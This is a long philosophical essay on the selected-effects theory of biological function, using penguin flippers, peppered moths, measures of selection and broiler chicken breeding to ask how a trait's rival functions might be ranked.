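Penguins descend from birds that could fly. The last of these may have resembled the thick-billed murre, a living seabird that uses its wings both to fly and to swim underwater. In 2013, National Geographic reported on a study that measured how much energy murres use for flying and for diving. John Speakman, one of the researchers, told The Conversation that a wing cannot be good at both, because as it gets better at diving it gets worse at flying.

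Penguins lost the ability to fly about 60 million years ago, according to Inside Science, but their wings went on changing. EarthSky describes *Pakudyptes*, a New Zealand penguin that lived 24 million years ago and had wing bones intermediate in shape between those of other fossil penguins and those of living ones. Live Science reports that some genes in living penguins probably shortened the wing, and that others may have stiffened it by turning muscle into tendon.

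Someone who asks why penguins have flippers may want to know how the limb arose. Neither flying nor swimming explains why penguins have forelimbs at all, because the dinosaurs that birds evolved from already had them. Selection for flight explains how some of those forelimbs became wings.

If the question is why the limb spread, the answer depends on whether we call it a wing or a flipper. Wings presumably became common among the ancestors of penguins because they were good for flying, and flippers became common among early penguins because they were good for swimming.

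An anatomist is more likely to ask why the limb has its shape. Its basic plan comes from selection for flight, while its flat bones and stiff joints come from selection for swimming, since water is much denser than air and would bend a looser wing. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature whose current use differs from the one it was selected for, and Nautilus applies it to the flipper. The word suits the basic plan better than the stiffness, which was selected for swimming.

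Finally, the question may be why penguins still have flippers. They have kept them because they swim, and a penguin with weak flippers catches less food. Selection for flight stopped maintaining the limb about 60 million years ago.

The explanatory rule therefore picks out flight, swimming, both or neither, depending on the question. It could rank flight and swimming only if one of the questions had priority, and neither Neander's definition nor the passage about koalas gives a reason to think so. Others could supply a reason, but either choice causes a problem. If statements of function are about why a trait is still here, swimming comes first, but then the explanatory rule is just the modern-history rule under another name. If they are about how a limb of this kind first became established, flight comes first, and the rule has the same problem as one that says a swift's feathers are for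 insulation.

Neander might have accepted this. Nanay (2012) reports in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* that Neander and Alex Rosenberg explicitly agreed that the function a biologist attributes to a trait depends on what the biologist is trying to explain. But this agreement doesn't provide a method for choosing between two conflicting answers.

One option is to leave functions unranked. Like the duck's foot, a murre's wing does two jobs at different times, and a biologist can say which selection explains which feature without deciding which job is primary.

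This is less satisfying when the two histories set different standards for the same limb. Suppose a penguin chick hatches with long, light, flexible wings. They may be better than its parents' wings for flying, even though the chick is too heavy to take off, but they are much worse for swimming. Any vet would call them defective, which suggests that people do rank these histories. Someone who prefers to leave functions unranked can reply that the vet judges the wings by swimming because the vet is asking what the penguin needs to survive.

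The reply works because flight no longer matters to penguins. It would not help with the drug-seeking reward system, where both histories still matter. If we leave that system's functions unranked, we have to accept that there is no single answer to whether it is malfunctioning, which may be true but is of little use to a doctor.

### Dividing a lineage where selection changes

Neander later made a proposal that would remove flight from the flipper's functions. She was replying to Nanay's objection that the selected-effects theory is circular. The theory bases a heart's function on what earlier hearts did, but on the accounts Nanay considers least problematic, an organ is a heart because it has the function of pumping.

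Neander and Rosenberg answered in 2012 that selection within a lineage settles both a trait's function and its type. As Nanay summarises their answer, organs form lineages, such as the one that runs from a mother's heart to her child's, and changes in selection divide each lineage into parts. If there is selection for doing *F* in some part of a lineage, the traits in that part have the function *F* and belong to the same type, so neither the function nor the type has to be known first.

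*Note on the individuation of biological traits* (Capraru, 2018) describes an earlier example from Neander that suits this approach. The gill arches of jawless fish, the jaw bones of reptiles and the ear bones of mammals are the same inherited structure at different stages of modification. Neander accepted this in 2002 but argued that ear bones are also a type of their own, partly because they are for hearing, so a human ear bone is not a malfunctioning jaw bone.

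Early in the penguin lineage, selection favoured wings for flying. Later, when the birds resembled murres, it favoured wings for both flying and swimming, and most recently it has favoured them for swimming alone. Living penguins belong to this last period, so their flippers are for swimming and are not failed wings. Flight is not even a secondary function of these flippers.

The modern-history rule leads to the same verdict, but the two proposals differ. Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths look back from the present over a limited period. Neander and Rosenberg, as Nanay reports them, ask which part of the lineage a trait belongs to, and a part can last for any length of time. Capraru restates their view as being about organs that "have (recently)" undergone selection. Nanay's summary doesn't include the word "recently", so Capraru may have added it, and it is weak evidence that Neander had come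 to accept a time limit.

In summarising the proposal, Nanay also says only that traits have a function in the part of the lineage where selection favours that function. We can conclude that penguins' flippers are *not* for flying only if we add that a trait loses the function when that part of the lineage ends. This addition is natural, since dividing the lineage would otherwise have little point, and it would also deal with vestiges such as the eyes of cavefish. But it makes function depend on continuing selection, so Schwartz's worry about useful traits that have stopped varying applies to the proposal.

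With this addition, dividing the lineage gives most of the same results as a recency rule for functions that have lapsed. It does not rank by importance the functions that selection favours during the same period. A murre's wing belongs to a part of its lineage in which selection favours both flying and swimming, so the proposal assigns it both functions but does not rank them.

It is also not always clear where one part of the selection history ends and the next begins. The first wing that happened to be slightly better for diving had no history of selection for diving. New variants usually appear by small steps within an existing lineage, and *Selection is Inescapable*, a recent defence of selected effects, argues that they inherit the functions of their predecessors. On this view, the first such wing was still for flying. But as selection for diving strengthened and selection for flying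 weakened, there may have been no single generation in which the function changed.

Nanay was not satisfied with the reply to the circularity objection, arguing that we must already have identified an organ in a mother's body as a heart before we can say that her son's heart is in the same lineage. Capraru answers that the lineage can be traced one generation at a time. A person's kidneys develop through mechanisms inherited from the parents, and biologists can describe this inheritance in physical and chemical terms without mentioning what kidneys are for. The parents' kidneys are connected to the grandparents' in the same way, and so on back ten million years. Kidneys can change greatly over that time without breaking the lineage, because the change in each generation is small.

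This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity. It also shows how much depends on the division. The same small steps connect a penguin's flipper to a flying bird's wing and a dinosaur's front leg, so descent alone cannot show which earlier limbs are relevant to the flipper's function.

### Whether selection sorts traits or helps create them

The explanatory rule assumes that selection can explain why a trait is there. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection can never explain why a particular individual has a trait. He compared selection to a school that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can. That child can read because someone taught them. In the same way, selection may explain why all penguins have flippers, but not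 why any particular penguin has them.

On this view, selection only removes some variants and leaves others, and mutation has to create the variants first. Neander disagreed, in one 1988 paper and two 1995 papers, because selection is cumulative. By spreading one variant, selection can make a further variant that builds on it much more likely to appear.

This effect can be large. Suppose that one mutation shortens a bird's wing, and that a second, which occurs in one birth in 100,000, stiffens the wing but is useful only if the wing is already short. If only one bird in each generation has a short wing, the combination will take 100,000 generations to appear on average. If selection has spread the short wing to all 10,000 birds in a population, the combination will appear in about one generation in ten. Selection made the combination 10,000 times more likely in any given generation, although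 it did not cause the second mutation. In this sense it helped to create the stiff, short wing as well as to preserve it.

Much of this is compatible with what Sober said. In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) carefully states Sober's claim that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has, rather than the same individual having different ones. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* points out that a person can accept this and still think selection explains why a type of trait arises in a population. But Neander thought that cumulative selection also helps to explain the traits of individuals.

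Whether selection explains why a particular penguin has flippers may depend on whether that penguin could have had different parents. Many philosophers think that no individual could have, a view called origin essentialism. If they are right, a different course of selection would have led to a different bird, not to this same penguin with ordinary wings. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, finds it surprising that the reach of a biological explanation should depend on such metaphysics, and blames a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation. On a different test, from the philosopher Michael Strevens, selection can help to explain why an individual has a trait.

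The dispute about individuals may not matter for functions, because Garson holds that functions explain facts about populations, and both sides accept that selection can explain those. But Neander's point about cumulative selection makes it harder to use explanation to choose between histories. Flippers are modified wings, so without selection for flight there would almost certainly be no flippers. If selection explains a trait whenever it made the trait more likely to appear, then selection for flight helps to explain the flipper, and so does whatever selection once shaped the front legs of dinosaurs, even though nobody thinks that flippers are for walking.

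Neander's definition avoids this result by counting only what earlier items of the same type did. A dinosaur's leg is not a flipper, so what it did is irrelevant. But this excludes walking and flying because of how limbs are classified into types, not because of what explains the flipper. The explanatory rule needs something like the division of lineages before it can give a definite answer.

### When the function is a poor explanation

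Christie and colleagues question whether selected functions explain traits as well as Neander supposed. They accept that selected functions explain traits in simple cases. For example, if biting flies always avoid stripes, striped zebras suffer fewer bites and leave more young until all zebras have stripes. Reducing bites is then a fair summary of why the stripes are there.

Now suppose that the flies also evolve, and come to prefer whatever pattern is most common among the animals they bite. When most of those animals are plain, stripes protect a zebra because they are rare. If stripes became common, the flies would adapt and stripes would attract them. Christie and colleagues, who do not claim that zebras really evolved this way, argue that the selected-effects theory assigns stripes the same function in both stories and leaves out the most important fact about the second, that stripes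 worked because they were rare.

The Gouldian finch of northern Australia is a real case. Some of these birds have red heads and others have black. Red-headed birds produce more testosterone and drive black-headed birds away from nesting holes, but where red-headed birds are common, they spend so much time and energy fighting one another that they raise fewer young. The two types persist in the wild at a ratio of about one red to three black.

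The Hawk and Dove model that Griffiths used shows how such a ratio can arise. Let *V* be the value of a nesting hole, *C* the cost of losing a fight, and *p* the proportion of Hawks. Two Hawks fight, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Doves share. The average results are

Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

If *C* is greater than *V*, these are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*, and the mixture settles there. If the finches fitted the model exactly, one red bird in four would mean that the harm from losing a fight is four times the value of a nesting hole.

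The selected function of the red-headed finches' high testosterone is to defeat rivals for nesting holes, but this does not explain why only a quarter of the birds have it. Christie and colleagues add that it also poorly explains why there are any red-headed finches, because models suggest that a population of only red-headed birds would collapse. The explanation has to include how the two types of finch affect each other.

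Christie and colleagues' other example is a plant that lives where some years bring drought. If all its seeds sprout the next spring, a drought would kill them all, so some plants produce seeds that sprout in different years. Spreading the risk this way can help even if it lowers the average yield. They compare a type that multiplies by 1 in good years and by 0.5 in bad years with one that multiplies by 0.71 in both. The first has the higher yearly average, 0.75. But after one good year and one bad, 1,000 of the first type have become 500, while 1,000 of the second have become about 504. The second type does better because of its results over both kinds of year, so citing what it does well in only one kind leaves out half the explanation.

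The challenge applies to the modern-history rule as much as to the explanatory one, because any period of selection, recent or ancient, can contain droughts or rivals.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function was never the whole explanation of a trait. Even in the simple zebra story, a full explanation would include the genes involved, the available alternatives and the state of the ancestral population. Okasha thinks it is enough that nobody could understand why there are red-headed finches without knowing that they win nesting holes. For Okasha, the theory's main attraction is that it makes functions objective. This requires that a trait's function could be worked out from its complete history, but it need not be possible to work out the history from the function.

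Okasha also answers the objection that the red-headed finches' aggression has no function if their share of the population has only fallen. This would happen if a population began with only red-headed birds, and a few black-headed ones arrived and increased. It might then seem that selection never favoured the aggression. Okasha replies that selection maintains the aggression once the proportions settle, because red-headed birds that stopped winning nesting holes would soon disappear. This reply is close to Griffiths's argument about Doves, and it works only if selection that maintains a trait counts as well as selection that first spreads it.

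This is a good defence of the selected-effects theory, but it makes the explanatory rule less useful for choosing between selection histories. If a function only has to be an indispensable part of the explanation, flight could count as a function of the flipper, since nobody could understand the flipper's skeleton without it.

Christie and colleagues think the theory does especially badly with communication, which many of its supporters most want to explain. A warning call is useful only if others respond to it, and responding is useful only if the calls are reliable, so the success of each behaviour depends on how common the other is. Okasha answers with a model in which a sender sees which of two situations holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver then chooses one of two actions, and both benefit if the action suits the situation. If the two situations are equally likely, a reliable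 code always evolves in this model, and once it has evolved, no mutant can do better. The function of each signal is then to produce the right action. With three or more situations, or if the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, evolution does not always produce such a code.

Okasha does concede one kind of case. Among side-blotched lizards in California, males with orange throats defend large territories, males with blue throats defend smaller ones, and males with yellow throats look like females and sneak in to mate. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange, so their numbers rise and fall in a cycle and none wins for good. Okasha thinks that these strategies have no functions, because at any time most of the lizards are using one that selection is working against. Yet the selected-effects theory gives each strategy the function of doing whatever helped it in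 the periods when it was increasing. Requiring a trait to be useful now would make the functions appear and disappear with each cycle.

The theory is not obviously wrong here. When orange males are declining, their success in defending territory does not explain the decline, but it may well explain why any orange males remain, since the strategy would have died out without their earlier gains. Whether the orange strategy has a function then depends, as with the flipper, on whether one is asking why a trait exists at all or why it is as common as it is.

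## Nose hairs, chloride channels and functions by degree

Nose hairs trap dust before it reaches the lungs. The CFTR channel, a protein in cell membranes, lets chloride ions through, which helps the body move water to where it is needed. Past selection favoured both traits, so both have functions on the selected-effects theory. But selection favoured the channel far more strongly. A person without nose hairs might catch a few more infections, while a person whose CFTR channels don't work has cystic fibrosis, which causes severe lung disease, poor digestion and, in men, infertility.

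The philosopher John Matthewson used this pair in 2020 to raise a problem for the theory. Biologists and philosophers usually treat functions as all or nothing. They say storing bile is a function of the gall bladder, not that it is a function to some extent. But selection comes in degrees. If selection creates functions, either some amount of it is enough for a full function, or functions come in degrees too.

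Matthewson thinks selection varies in ways besides strength. It can be recent or ancient, and the members of a population can compete intensely or hardly at all. Selection can also favour a structure for two effects, one more strongly than the other. The shape of the white of the human eye matters for vision, and its pale colour lets other people see where someone is looking. A mutation that blurred an ancestor's sight would probably have reduced fitness more than one that made the ancestor's gaze harder to follow. So selection can favour one of a trait's functions more than another, even if both are equally old and both help to explain the trait.

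### Where a threshold might go

Matthewson can find no good place for a threshold that would keep functions all or nothing. If any selection were enough, almost every feature of an organism would have a vast number of functions, since most features must have helped some ancestor at some time. If only the most strongly selected effect counted, showing where someone is looking would not be a function of the white of the eye. Any threshold in between needs a reason for its position. People could agree on one, as lawmakers do for the age of adulthood, but functions would then depend on human choices, and a main attraction of the theory is that they don't. A blurred threshold wouldn't help, because its position would also need a reason.

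Population genetics suggests one candidate, based on a biological difference rather than convenience. In a small population, luck can outweigh a slight advantage, so geneticists often look at *Ns*, the population size multiplied by the advantage. Chance mostly determines which variant prevails when *Ns* is well below 1, and selection mostly determines it when *Ns* is well above 1.

But Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, modelled a gene with two versions and found that the effect of selection rises smoothly with *Ns*, most steeply around 1. They also simulated a trait that depends on 1,000 genes, each with an *Ns* of only 0.4. Selection barely changed the odds of any one gene having either version, but it moved the trait far from the value expected by chance. A threshold of 1, applied gene by gene, would imply that none of these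 genes had undergone enough selection to have a function.

### What degrees of function would cost

Matthewson tentatively prefers the view that functions come in degrees. On this view, an effect is a function to the degree that selection favoured the trait for producing that effect. Bourrat similarly holds that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion, but only to a very slight degree.

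One problem is that it becomes hard to say that anything is *not* a function. Perhaps an unusually quiet heart once harmed an ancestor because nobody noticed that it was failing. If so, making a noise is to some tiny degree a function of the heart, even though it is the theory's stock example of an accidental effect. One possible reply is that selection could have favoured the noise only if some hearts pumped equally well but more quietly, and perhaps there were no such hearts. But even if this reply works for heart noise, many other slight functions would remain.

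More functions also mean more ways to malfunction. Many philosophers of medicine hold that a condition is a disease only if some part of the body or mind fails to perform its function. They want this requirement to stop doctors from calling whatever their society dislikes a disease, as some nineteenth-century American doctors did when they described a mental illness, "drapetomania", that supposedly made enslaved people run away. But the requirement excludes very little if a determined doctor can nearly always find some slight function that has failed. Philosophers could require the failure of a substantial function, but then they would need a threshold after all. They could instead let disease come in degrees, but that would complicate decisions such as who qualifies for state support and which treatments count as cures rather than enhancements.

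Theories that base mental content on function face a stranger problem. On such a theory, a belief might be about rain because of what the belief-forming system was selected to do. The idea of a slight function is fairly clear, but Matthewson admits that it is unclear what it would mean for a belief to be slightly about rain.

These drawbacks do not clearly favour a rival theory. Some philosophers base functions on a part's contribution to survival, and others on what is statistically normal, but contribution and normality also seem to come in degrees.

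### Any selection at all

Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, defends the view that any degree of selection for an effect makes it a full function, a threshold Matthewson dismisses as too low. The line between some selection and none is not arbitrary, and the existing definitions can stay as they are. Neander's "the/a proper function" already allowed a trait to have several functions, and nobody had supposed that all of them must have mattered equally to survival.

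The obvious objection is that this view yields too many functions. Kingsbury replies that we can ignore most of them. Any event has countless causes, and an explanation mentions only those that interest us, but the others are still causes. Likewise, our interests affect which functions we notice, not which ones exist.

Kingsbury also argues that many useful accidents would still count as accidents. A Bible in a soldier's breast pocket may stop a bullet, but that is not its function unless carrying one is heritable. If the soldier's descendants all carried Bibles because of the story, stopping bullets might become a function, which seems a reasonable result. Holding up glasses is not a function of noses, because there were never noseless people who had fewer children for lack of a place to rest their glasses. Kingsbury concedes that these examples do not show that the line between function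 and accident is in the right place. The sound of the heartbeat is a harder case, since variation in loudness is at least conceivable.

On disease, Kingsbury replies that nobody is likely to justify a diagnosis by citing a benefit too small for biologists to have noticed. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how people will behave. If someone did find such a benefit, Matthewson could call its loss only a slight dysfunction, whereas Kingsbury would have to call it the failure of a full function.

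The answer about mental content is better. In Millikan's theory, beliefs have the function of helping people satisfy their desires through reasoning. The belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella, and normally this keeps them dry only if it does rain, so the belief is about rain. Giving beliefs other functions doesn't change what they are about, because only this function determines that. However, this answer defends Millikan's theory in particular. Shea (2024) argues in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* that a theory of content uses evolutionary functions to identify results that natural selection has systematically kept stable. In Kingsbury's limiting case, a single ancestor outbred its competitors because of the trait, which hardly seems systematic.

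### When selection reverses

Matthewson's example of change over time is the peppered moth, which rests on trees by day and has a pale form and a black form. In the nineteenth century, soot from British factories darkened the trees, and black moths became common because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, the pale form recovered.

Biologists have measured this selection unusually well. In 1924 J. B. S. Haldane calculated that black moths in Manchester must have had a 50 per cent advantage in each generation, assuming that they had risen from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in the 50 generations after 1848. Cook and Turner (2020), in *Fifty per cent and all that*, think 15 to 30 per cent is more plausible, because the result depends heavily on the last few per cent of the rise. They report a disadvantage of 20 to 30 per cent in industrial regions when black moths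 later declined. Thompson (2026), in *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug*, cites a lower estimate, an average of about 11 per cent across 26 British sites, with a range from 2 to 21.

After sceptics questioned whether birds were responsible for the decline of black moths, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a garden near Cambridge. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Black moths were about 9 per cent less likely than pale ones to survive each day, which is enough to explain their decline because a moth lives for several days. Majerus had watched birds eat about a quarter of the moths that disappeared.

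Matthewson says that both colours now have functions, but not in the same way, because the function of black colouring is waning. Kingsbury sees no need to treat them differently, and says that both colours are for camouflage in the same way and to the same extent, but that black moths now live where their colour seldom performs its function. Kingsbury's distinction between having a function and performing it is sound, and it explains most of what seems different about the two colours. But it leaves out the decades of selection against black moths, which would be important under the modern-history rule.

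The moth also shows how to add up selection over time. If *Q* is the proportion of black moths and *s* their advantage, Cook and Turner's simpler formula, which ignores pale genes hidden in black moths, is equivalent to

*n* ln(1 + *s*) = ln[*Qₙ*/(1 − *Qₙ*)] − ln[*Q*₀/(1 − *Q*₀)].

The left side adds up the selection over *n* generations, and the right side depends only on the proportions at the start and the end. Haldane's figures give a total of 9.2 in favour of black moths, or about 20 per cent per generation. At a site on the Wirral, near Liverpool, black moths fell from 94.2 per cent to 2.7 per cent between 1959 and 2002. That is a total of 6.4 in favour of pale moths, or about 16 per cent per generation.

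These figures come from different places, so they do not show that selection for black was greater overall. In any one place, if black moths rise from 1 per cent to 99 and then fall back to 1, the total selection for black must equal the total against it, however long each change took. The net amount is then zero, just as it would be if selection had never favoured either colour. Anyone who wants to say that black colouring has a function must therefore count only the periods when selection favoured it.

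Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks what justifies this, since the bad periods explain how common black moths are today as much as the good ones do. Kingsbury answers that someone who asks what a colour is for naturally looks at the times when it was useful. Dewey objects that this is backwards, because selected effects were supposed to deserve special attention for what they explain. As with the orange-throated lizards, part of the answer may be that hardly any black moths would be left without the good periods. That is a reason to count the good periods, but it does not settle how much they should count once selection has reversed.

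### Ranking functions by the amount of selection

The weighting rule ranks a trait's functions by the amount of selection behind each, so when two functions require different behaviour, the trait should be judged by the one with more selection behind it. The rule is built from Matthewson's view that more selection makes for more of a function, but he does not propose it. He grades functions one at a time, does not rank rival histories by their total selection, and doubts that anyone will find a single measure that combines strength, age and competition.

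The rule can apply even if functions do not come in degrees. Someone who agrees with Kingsbury that the white of the eye has two full functions could still rank vision above showing where one is looking, because selection for vision was stronger. But the rule needs a way to measure selection, and the choice of measure can change the ranking.

Suppose that selection favoured a trait for one effect with an advantage of 0.01 per generation over 1,000 generations, and for another with an advantage of 0.001 per generation over 100,000 generations. Selection for the first effect was ten times as intense, but total selection, calculated as advantage multiplied by generations, was 10 for the first and 100 for the second. Neither measure is obviously right, because intensity leaves out how long selection lasted, and the total counts remote generations the same as recent ones, although Matthewson thought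 that age matters.

The total of 100 may also count generations in which no selection happened. Selection needs variation, so it stops when one variant has replaced all the others. By the moth formula, in a population with a million copies of a gene, a new variant needs a total of only about 28 to go from one copy to all but one. With an advantage of 0.001, that takes about 28,000 generations. No selection happened in the other 72,000 unless new variants appeared.

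In practice, mutation usually supplies new variants, and maintaining selection removes the worse ones. Haldane showed in 1937 that, surprisingly, the average fitness a population loses through this process does not depend on how harmful the mutation is. Suppose each organism has one copy of a gene, and one copy in 100,000 mutates to a harmful version in each generation. If the harmful version lowers fitness by 0.001, it builds up until about 1 per cent of the population has it. If it lowers fitness by 0.5, selection keeps it down to about 0.002 per cent. The average loss of fitness across the population is 0.00001 in both cases, because the worse mutation is correspondingly rarer.

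By this measure, nose hairs and chloride channels could score the same if mutations damaged both equally often and selection was strong enough to control those mutations. That is a poor result for a rule meant to distinguish them. Measuring how much a broken version harms the organism would restore the difference, but that harm is not the amount of selection that has taken place.

### Selection measured in bits

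Another approach is to measure what selection has achieved. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the genetic information in a result as the negative logarithm of the probability of that result arising by chance. A variant that starts at 1 per cent of the population has a 1 per cent chance of taking over by luck. If selection makes it take over, the gain is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. The gain is the same whether the variant's advantage was 0.01 or 0.001, so this measure differs from both the intensity and the duration of selection. Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated around 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began, some 500 million years ago.

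Hledík and colleagues use a more general definition, which also covers cases where selection makes an outcome likelier without guaranteeing it. They compare the probability of each outcome *u* with selection, ψ(*u*), and without it, φ(*u*):

*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂[ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*)].

Suppose a gene has two versions, and without selection an organism would be equally likely to have either. If selection raises the probability of the better version to 0.9, then *D* is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. If selection makes the better version certain, *D* is 1 bit, and further selection cannot raise it.

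Hledík and colleagues distinguish accumulating information from maintaining it. In one of their simulations, they switched on selection in a population where the two versions of a gene had been equally likely. Information rose, then levelled off. Selection continued because mutation kept producing the worse version, but it now only preserved what the population had gained. The cost of selection, which they measure by how much fitness varies among individuals, never fell to zero.

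A ranking by accumulated bits would therefore favour the selection that built a trait, and a ranking by total cost would favour whatever selection has maintained it longest. For the penguin's flipper, selection for flight might rank high on bits because it turned a forelimb into a wing, although selection for swimming also reshaped the limb. Swimming has the advantage on cost because it has maintained the flipper for the some 60 million years since penguins stopped flying. Choosing between these measures is largely the same as choosing between explaining how a trait arose and explaining why it is still there, a choice the weighting rule was supposed to avoid.

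Cost and information can also differ enormously for a single gene. In a population of *N* organisms, very weak selection can accumulate up to *N* bits for each unit of cost. Selection so strong that only carriers of a new variant can breed accumulates only one bit per unit. Much of the cost of strong selection comes from making a variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result. Reversals also add to the cost. A population of moths that turns black and then pale again undergoes selection in both directions but may end up with no more information than it had at the start.

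Counting the places in an organism's DNA where selection now removes mutations can greatly overestimate how much information selection has added. Each place counts for up to two bits, because there are four possible DNA letters. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows this in a standard model of evolution, using a genome of 5 million letters in which every letter affects the value of all the others. Starting from a random genome, the population adopts only about 17 improvements, one after another, before any further single change would make things worse. Selection then resists change at all 5 million places, so the count gives 10 million bits, although almost the whole sequence is still random.

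This model is extreme, because in real genomes most letters don't interact with all the others. But it shows that selection can maintain a sequence it did almost nothing to produce, so a history of maintenance can look far more important than it was.

Even with an agreed measure, ranking two functions of one trait would require dividing the selection between them. Geneticists can estimate how much selection acts on a gene. *A deep catalogue of protein-coding variation in 983,578 individuals* estimates that losing one working copy of a human gene lowers fitness by 7.3 per cent on average, with a median of 2.1 per cent across 16,710 genes. *Bayesian estimation of gene constraint from an evolutionary model with gene features* points out that such estimates can be compared between genes and even between species. But these measure the harm from losing everything the gene does. To rank vision above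 showing where one is looking, a biologist would need to know how selection acted on mutations that affected only one of these functions. Nobody has a record of those mutations, whereas developers can at least log how they trained a model.

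## Broiler chickens and the step from function to an animal's good

Selection of chickens for meat has been so recent and so fast that scientists can measure its effects, which nobody can do for the feather or the flipper. The domestic chicken descends from junglefowl, and *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* puts its domestication between 5,000 and 10,000 years ago. For most of that time meat was not the main aim. Siegel (2023), in *Broiler genetics and the future outlook*, writes that chicken meat stopped being a by-product of the egg industry only in the past hundred years. In 1945 an American competition called "Chicken of Tomorrow" sought better meat birds, and breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial broilers, which are chickens raised for meat.

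The lineage therefore has two very different selection histories. A wild junglefowl has to find food and escape predators, so natural selection presumably favoured muscle that grew no faster than the rest of the body could bear. Breeders have favoured birds that put on the most meat from the least feed. If fast growth makes walking difficult, the two kinds of selection favoured different growth rates, so the same chick has conflicting functions.

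### What breeding did to growth and walking

Researchers at the University of Alberta compared old and new strains of chicken. Canadian scientists had founded two flocks, in 1957 and 1978, mostly from the commercial meat birds of the time, and later scientists bred them without selecting for any trait. The researchers raised 180 chicks of each strain alongside 180 of a commercial strain from 2005, the Ross 308. All the birds could eat as much as they wanted of the same feed. After 56 days the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 and the 2005 birds 4,202. As a share of the body, the main breast muscle was about 80 per cent larger in the 2005 birds than in the 1957 ones.

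Because the birds lived in the same conditions, most of the difference must be genetic. The feed followed the recommendations for the Ross 308, which may have given that strain some advantage, but hardly enough to explain a bird more than four times as heavy. The experiment measured growth but not how well the birds walked.

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports how well birds walked in 176 commercial flocks belonging to five British producers. Trained vets visited each flock, usually about three days before slaughter, and scored at least 250 birds from 0, for a normal gait, to 5, for a bird that could not stand. Of about 51,000 birds, with an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent scored 3 or more, the level at which studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain. About 3.3 per cent could barely walk or could not walk at all. These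 figures probably understate the problem in Britain at the time, because the producers had volunteered and had a policy of killing severely lame birds.

The survey included no unselected flocks, so it cannot show how much of the lameness was due to breeding. But most of the conditions that went with worse walking also go with faster growth. Birds walked worse when they had fewer hours of darkness, during which chickens eat little, and when they were fed whole pellets, which they eat faster than broken ones. The average score differed by 0.24 points between the two main commercial breeds, about as much as Knowles and colleagues would expect from three more hours of darkness a day. One producer had only 8.5 per cent of birds scoring 3 or more at the vets' first visits, while the other four had between 23 and 30 per cent, so lameness on this scale was not inevitable even with modern birds.

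Newer studies mostly support a link with growth, though not for every kind of leg problem. In *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics*, slower-growing broilers walked better and had straighter legs than fast-growing ones at a similar weight, but they had more abnormalities in the growing ends of their bones. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found leg disorders in more than 10 per cent of the broilers that died or that farmers put down, with no significant difference between types of production. Because this figure is a share of deaths, it could be the same for two kinds of bird even if one went lame much less often.

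Breeders may not be able to make broilers grow much faster. According to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, fast-growing lines reach 2.2 kilograms in 34 or 35 days, and growth at the apparent biological limit would shorten that by only 1.2 days. Birds bred to reach that weight in 56 days would need 27 per cent more energy from feed, which helps to explain why producers prefer the fast-growing lines.

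### What the fast-growing muscle is for

Breeding meets the usual conditions for selection. Growth rate varies and is heritable, and fast-growing birds become parents more often. So all three rules can apply to the rate at which a broiler builds muscle.

Under the modern-history rule, the function of this rapid growth is to produce meat. When a broiler goes lame because its breast has outgrown its legs, its muscle growth is therefore functioning properly. Its legs may still be malfunctioning, since selection never stopped favouring legs for walking.

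This verdict is less secure if breeders also reject birds that grow too heavy to move around. Lameness on an ordinary farm has no direct effect on selection, because farmers send the whole flock to slaughter before any bird breeds. But the breeding companies' birds have to walk and mate. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that companies select male lines mainly for growth and efficiency, and female lines for reproduction as well as growth, although growth and reproduction tend to work against each other. If recent selection has favoured growth that leaves adults able to move and breed, the modern-history rule gives the trait that function too, without ranking the two functions.

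The explanatory rule ranks the functions of breast muscle differently depending on the question, as it did for the flipper. If the question is why chickens have the muscle, movement comes first, because their ancestors needed to beat their wings. But chickens grow so much of it in six weeks because people wanted meat, so meat comes first when the question is why it grows so fast.

Under the weighting rule, the answer again depends on whether we rank functions by the intensity of selection or by its total. Suppose breeders gave faster growth an advantage of 0.2 per generation for 50 generations, a total of 10, and natural selection had earlier given moderate growth an advantage of 0.001 per generation. Breeding was 200 times as intense, but natural selection would have matched its total in 10,000 generations, a short time in the history of wild birds. Meat therefore ranks first by intensity,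 but movement probably ranks first by total selection.

The rules therefore disagree about whether a lame broiler's muscle has grown as it should. Under the modern-history rule it probably has, but if total selection decides, it has grown too fast. Under the explanatory rule, either answer can be right.

### From functions to interests

The right ranking may not tell us what is good for the chicken, although some environmental philosophers do connect function with an organism's good. These philosophers are biocentrists, who believe that every living thing matters morally, including trees and bacteria that feel nothing. To defend this, they need to explain how anything can be good or bad for a tree. In *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*, Basl requires that the explanation not be arbitrary and not reduce the tree's good to the good of someone else, such as a person who likes shade.

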